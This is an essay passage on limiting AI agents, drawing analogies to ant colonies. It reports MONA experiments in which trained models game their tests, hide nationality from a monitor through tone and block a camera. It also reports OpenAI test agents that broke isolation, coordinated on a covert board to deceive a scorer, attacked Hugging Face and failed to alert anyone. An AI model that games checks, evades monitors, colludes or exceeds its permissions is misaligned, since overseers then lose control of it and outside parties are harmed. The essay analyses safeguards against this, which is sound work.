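The main drawback is reduced adaptability. In an early online discussion of ants and AI subagents, one participant argued that software can copy itself without error, so subagents need not develop anything like cancer. The reply was that subagents have to adjust to unforeseen conditions, so exact copying cannot keep them from going wrong. To rule out any change, the AI in charge would have to put their instructions in memory that nothing can alter, regularly wipe the rest and forbid them to store anything for long. Such subagents could not adapt, but the counterargument was that an AI might accept this if losing control of them would be worse.

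The objection holds for agents that keep nothing, but limits on memory can be less strict. An agent whose model never changes can still adjust to what it reads during a run, and loses only what it learned in earlier runs. If it needs an hour to learn how a company's software is organised, relearning takes an eighth of every eight-hour run and half of every two-hour run. Notes from the previous run would save most of that hour, but they could also carry over an aim that the limit was supposed to remove.

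### Training agents not to plan ahead

Designers can also leave the length of the run alone and change how far ahead training encourages an agent to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of doing this at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

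reward now + expected later rewards

so an agent can learn to do something harmful now because it pays off several steps later. MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing the results. The agent still learns to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were far too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had kept hidden. The model trained with MONA had a lower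 measured score but did better on the hidden tests.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which the monitor did not penalise. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

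In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the results hardly changed, so the penalty does not explain why the model hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training began.

The third experiment used a simple simulated grid. An agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each step. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view and pushed in both blocks, since the extra point outweighed the penalty for many extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

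Approval has to be based on a judgement made in advance. When the researchers instead based it on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model later made, the hidden signals came back.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned a stored answer. An agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA removes the reward for long-term scheming, but an agent might still scheme because of aims it acquired elsewhere in its training.

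MONA may also make agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. Agents now work for days and have caused real harm, so the case for MONA is stronger. But the experiments with language models had only two steps, and only the toy grid experiment had more, so they give little evidence of how MONA would affect an agent that works for a week.

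### The agents that found each other

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents organised themselves.

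OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer-security skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible, and many agents given an impossible task looked for a way to cheat. On 8 July, one of these agents worked out how to leave messages where others could read them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this shared message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

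About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, reasoning that it could "take over research". The new agent became the main coordinator of the agents' attempts to cheat. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

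The founder also passed on a mistake. The agents had found a way to obtain the right answers within hours, but they had concluded from a published paper about the test that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, the founder told its successor about the scorer in its messages, and hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find clues about how the scorer worked.

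### Agents with little to lose

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator told several long-running agents to recruit others, and they looked for agents with little budget left. They also approached agents that had already seen the answers and expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One of these had promised to take part but tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the results would "save hundreds", and it seems to have gone ahead. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

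Old ants similarly take on dangerous work because they have little future to lose. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of completing its task, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 500 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the group would gain 0.5 successes and lose 0.02. Short runs can therefore make a group more dangerous, because at any time more of its members are near the end of their runs and the group loses little by sacrificing them.

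An ant's sacrifice helps relatives that share her genes. These agents had no instructions to help each other, yet many of them reasoned about helping their "peers" or "the collective". One possible explanation, which Wijk and colleagues report but did not investigate, is that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. The altruism had limits. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment called off its own version because it judged that the others would learn too little to justify the risk to its task.

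MONA might not have prevented these sacrifices. It removes an agent's reward for preparing its own later steps, but many of these agents gave up their own chance of reward so that others could succeed.

No agent alerted OpenAI or anyone else outside the group. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead. When one agent asked the others whether it could email a real person to ask for access to some data, another vetoed this as manipulating an outsider, and the first obeyed. The agents could evidently restrain each other, but they rarely did so for the benefit of people outside the group.

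Some details of this account are uncertain. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, and these agents made errors. The investigators could trace the messages about the board, the handover and the recruitment to particular agents. Their counts of how many agents had a particular thought or motive are less reliable.

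### Notes that outlast their writers

The agents' runs were limited, but the project continued because its knowledge was in text that others could read. *Interactive Alignment* notes that official accounts do not suggest that the agents made copies of themselves. The paper compares what spread among them to memes, ideas that pass from mind to mind as genes pass from parent to offspring.

The agents' mailboxes are a small example of this. On 9 July, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and its mailbox gradually filled. Later, an agent examined someone else's mailbox, decided to adopt the convention and created its own.

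Deleting the notes did not stop agents from communicating. An earlier group had also used a board, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it replaced the system the agents had misused. Less than a day after the first agents of the new group started, some were exchanging messages again. The founder of the main board did not know that others had already started one that afternoon. Agents running the same model in similar circumstances could reinvent the board without inheriting any notes.

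The agents may have acquired the habit in training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff traced the breach to internal tests of an unreleased model on 7 May, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents had used unauthorised boards in training since that month. If agents with a board earned more reward, training would have made later versions more likely to look for one. The investigators did not examine whether this happened.

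Limits on the length of runs may still be useful. Many of the agents ran for several days, so the case does not show what a one-hour limit would have prevented. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process shut them down. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, the day before the company locked out the remaining agents. The loss of the coordinators was not the only cause, because the agents had also found little that helped them cheat. But the board remained, and a later group of agents found it and adopted the first group's method of signing messages to prove who had written them.

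Shared notes can keep a project going even when agents' runs are too short for it to survive by direct message. Suppose agents can recruit each other only by direct message, and each recruits 1.5 others during a two-day run. The project then grows by half with each generation of agents. If one-day runs halve the number of recruits, each agent recruits only 0.75 others, and the project dies out. On a shared board, however, agents can read a note and join after its writer has stopped, so the project can last as long as the notes do.

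Designers who limit runs therefore also need to limit where agents can write things that other agents can read. They could keep agents with unrelated tasks apart, delete shared notes after a fixed time or have someone check the notes before other agents read them. The board held about 63,000 separate messages besides the files, and a person who spent one minute on each message would need about 1,050 hours. An automated monitor could read them, but it might share the agents' blind spots. Banning shared notes would prevent agents from working as a team, which is often the reason for using many of them.

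### An agent's nearest equivalent to offspring

Unauthorised copies are the most obvious equivalent of offspring, but an AI agent can also influence later models by writing text that developers use as training data, or by doing research on the next model. Denying the agent access to the model's files prevents copying but not these other forms of influence.

A model can pass on a trait through training data that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), told one model that it was obsessed with cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too, and not only when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They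 also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another team found it in a small Gemma model from Google.

If a harmful aim can spread in the same way, developers cannot make an agent's output safe for training just by removing objectionable passages. They would also need to know which agent produced the text and whether they trust that agent. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If so, training the whole model on the same text might not pass on the trait. This explanation is hard to test on the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. The researchers also chose the trait in these experiments, so the results do not show that an agent could deliberately pass on an aim.

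AI agents can also affect later models more directly, by helping to build them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its codebase. People still direct much of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems become able to build their successors entirely by themselves, securing them, monitoring them and shaping their behaviour will matter much more. A fault in one model could then affect how it builds the next, with no person involved who could notice it.

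### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a legal limit on this kind of influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A company that trained a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

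In insect terms, this delays breeding but does not prevent it. The delay gives people time to find faults in a new model before it can influence its successor. If they miss a hidden aim, the model still has that aim when it starts work on its successor on day 61, so how useful the wait is depends on the tests people run during it.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the 14-day version also lets Anthropic use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. This makes sense because a stronger model may be better at finding weaknesses. But safety research includes working out how to train and monitor later models, so an agent with a hidden aim might influence its successors' values more through this work than through research that only makes them more capable.

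A waiting period would probably delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, only briefly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

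Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that 14-day waits would gain at most 84 days, assuming six more generations of models before people lost control and no progress during the waits. He considers this gain hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems, whatever its competitors do. Amodei thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

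Even short delays matter to AI companies. Anthropic separately postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that applied to all of them would reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying, but useful systems would still arrive later.

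### Separating agents by role

Companies could also separate the agents that work for customers or on the company's products from those that help build the next model. No agent would do both, and someone would have to check anything the first group produced before it entered training.

An aim that an agent picked up while working for a customer would then be less likely to reach later models. If developers had trained a new model on the OpenAI agents' messages, for example, it might have learned their methods of organising and their mistaken belief about the scorer. Separation would also make close supervision more practical. If 200 of a company's 10,000 agents worked on the next model, people could focus their most careful checks on that 2 per cent.

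Preventing AI agents from influencing later models would do less to stop defection than sterility does in insects, because an agent can defect without any interest in later models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to influence a successor to do their damage.

The boundary between the groups would be hard to keep. Honeybee workers that never lay an egg still help decide which larvae become queens. Similarly, an AI agent with no access to training could influence which models people build, by grading the candidates or writing the reports that people use to choose between them. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the investigators analysed the attack using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in it. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. Their findings may well affect how OpenAI trains its next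 models.

Strict separation would also deprive developers of useful training data, because agents that work for customers encounter problems that no test includes. It would also slow research if people had to replace the agents. For example, if people write 20% of the code used to build new models and can't write any faster, writing all of it would take them five times as long.

An older model could do most of that work instead, as it would during Amodei's waiting period. A company could make this permanent by letting only models that people had tested for at least a year help build new ones, and using newer models for everything else. A longer wait would give people more time to find a model's faults, but the company's research would fall further behind that of competitors who used their newest models.
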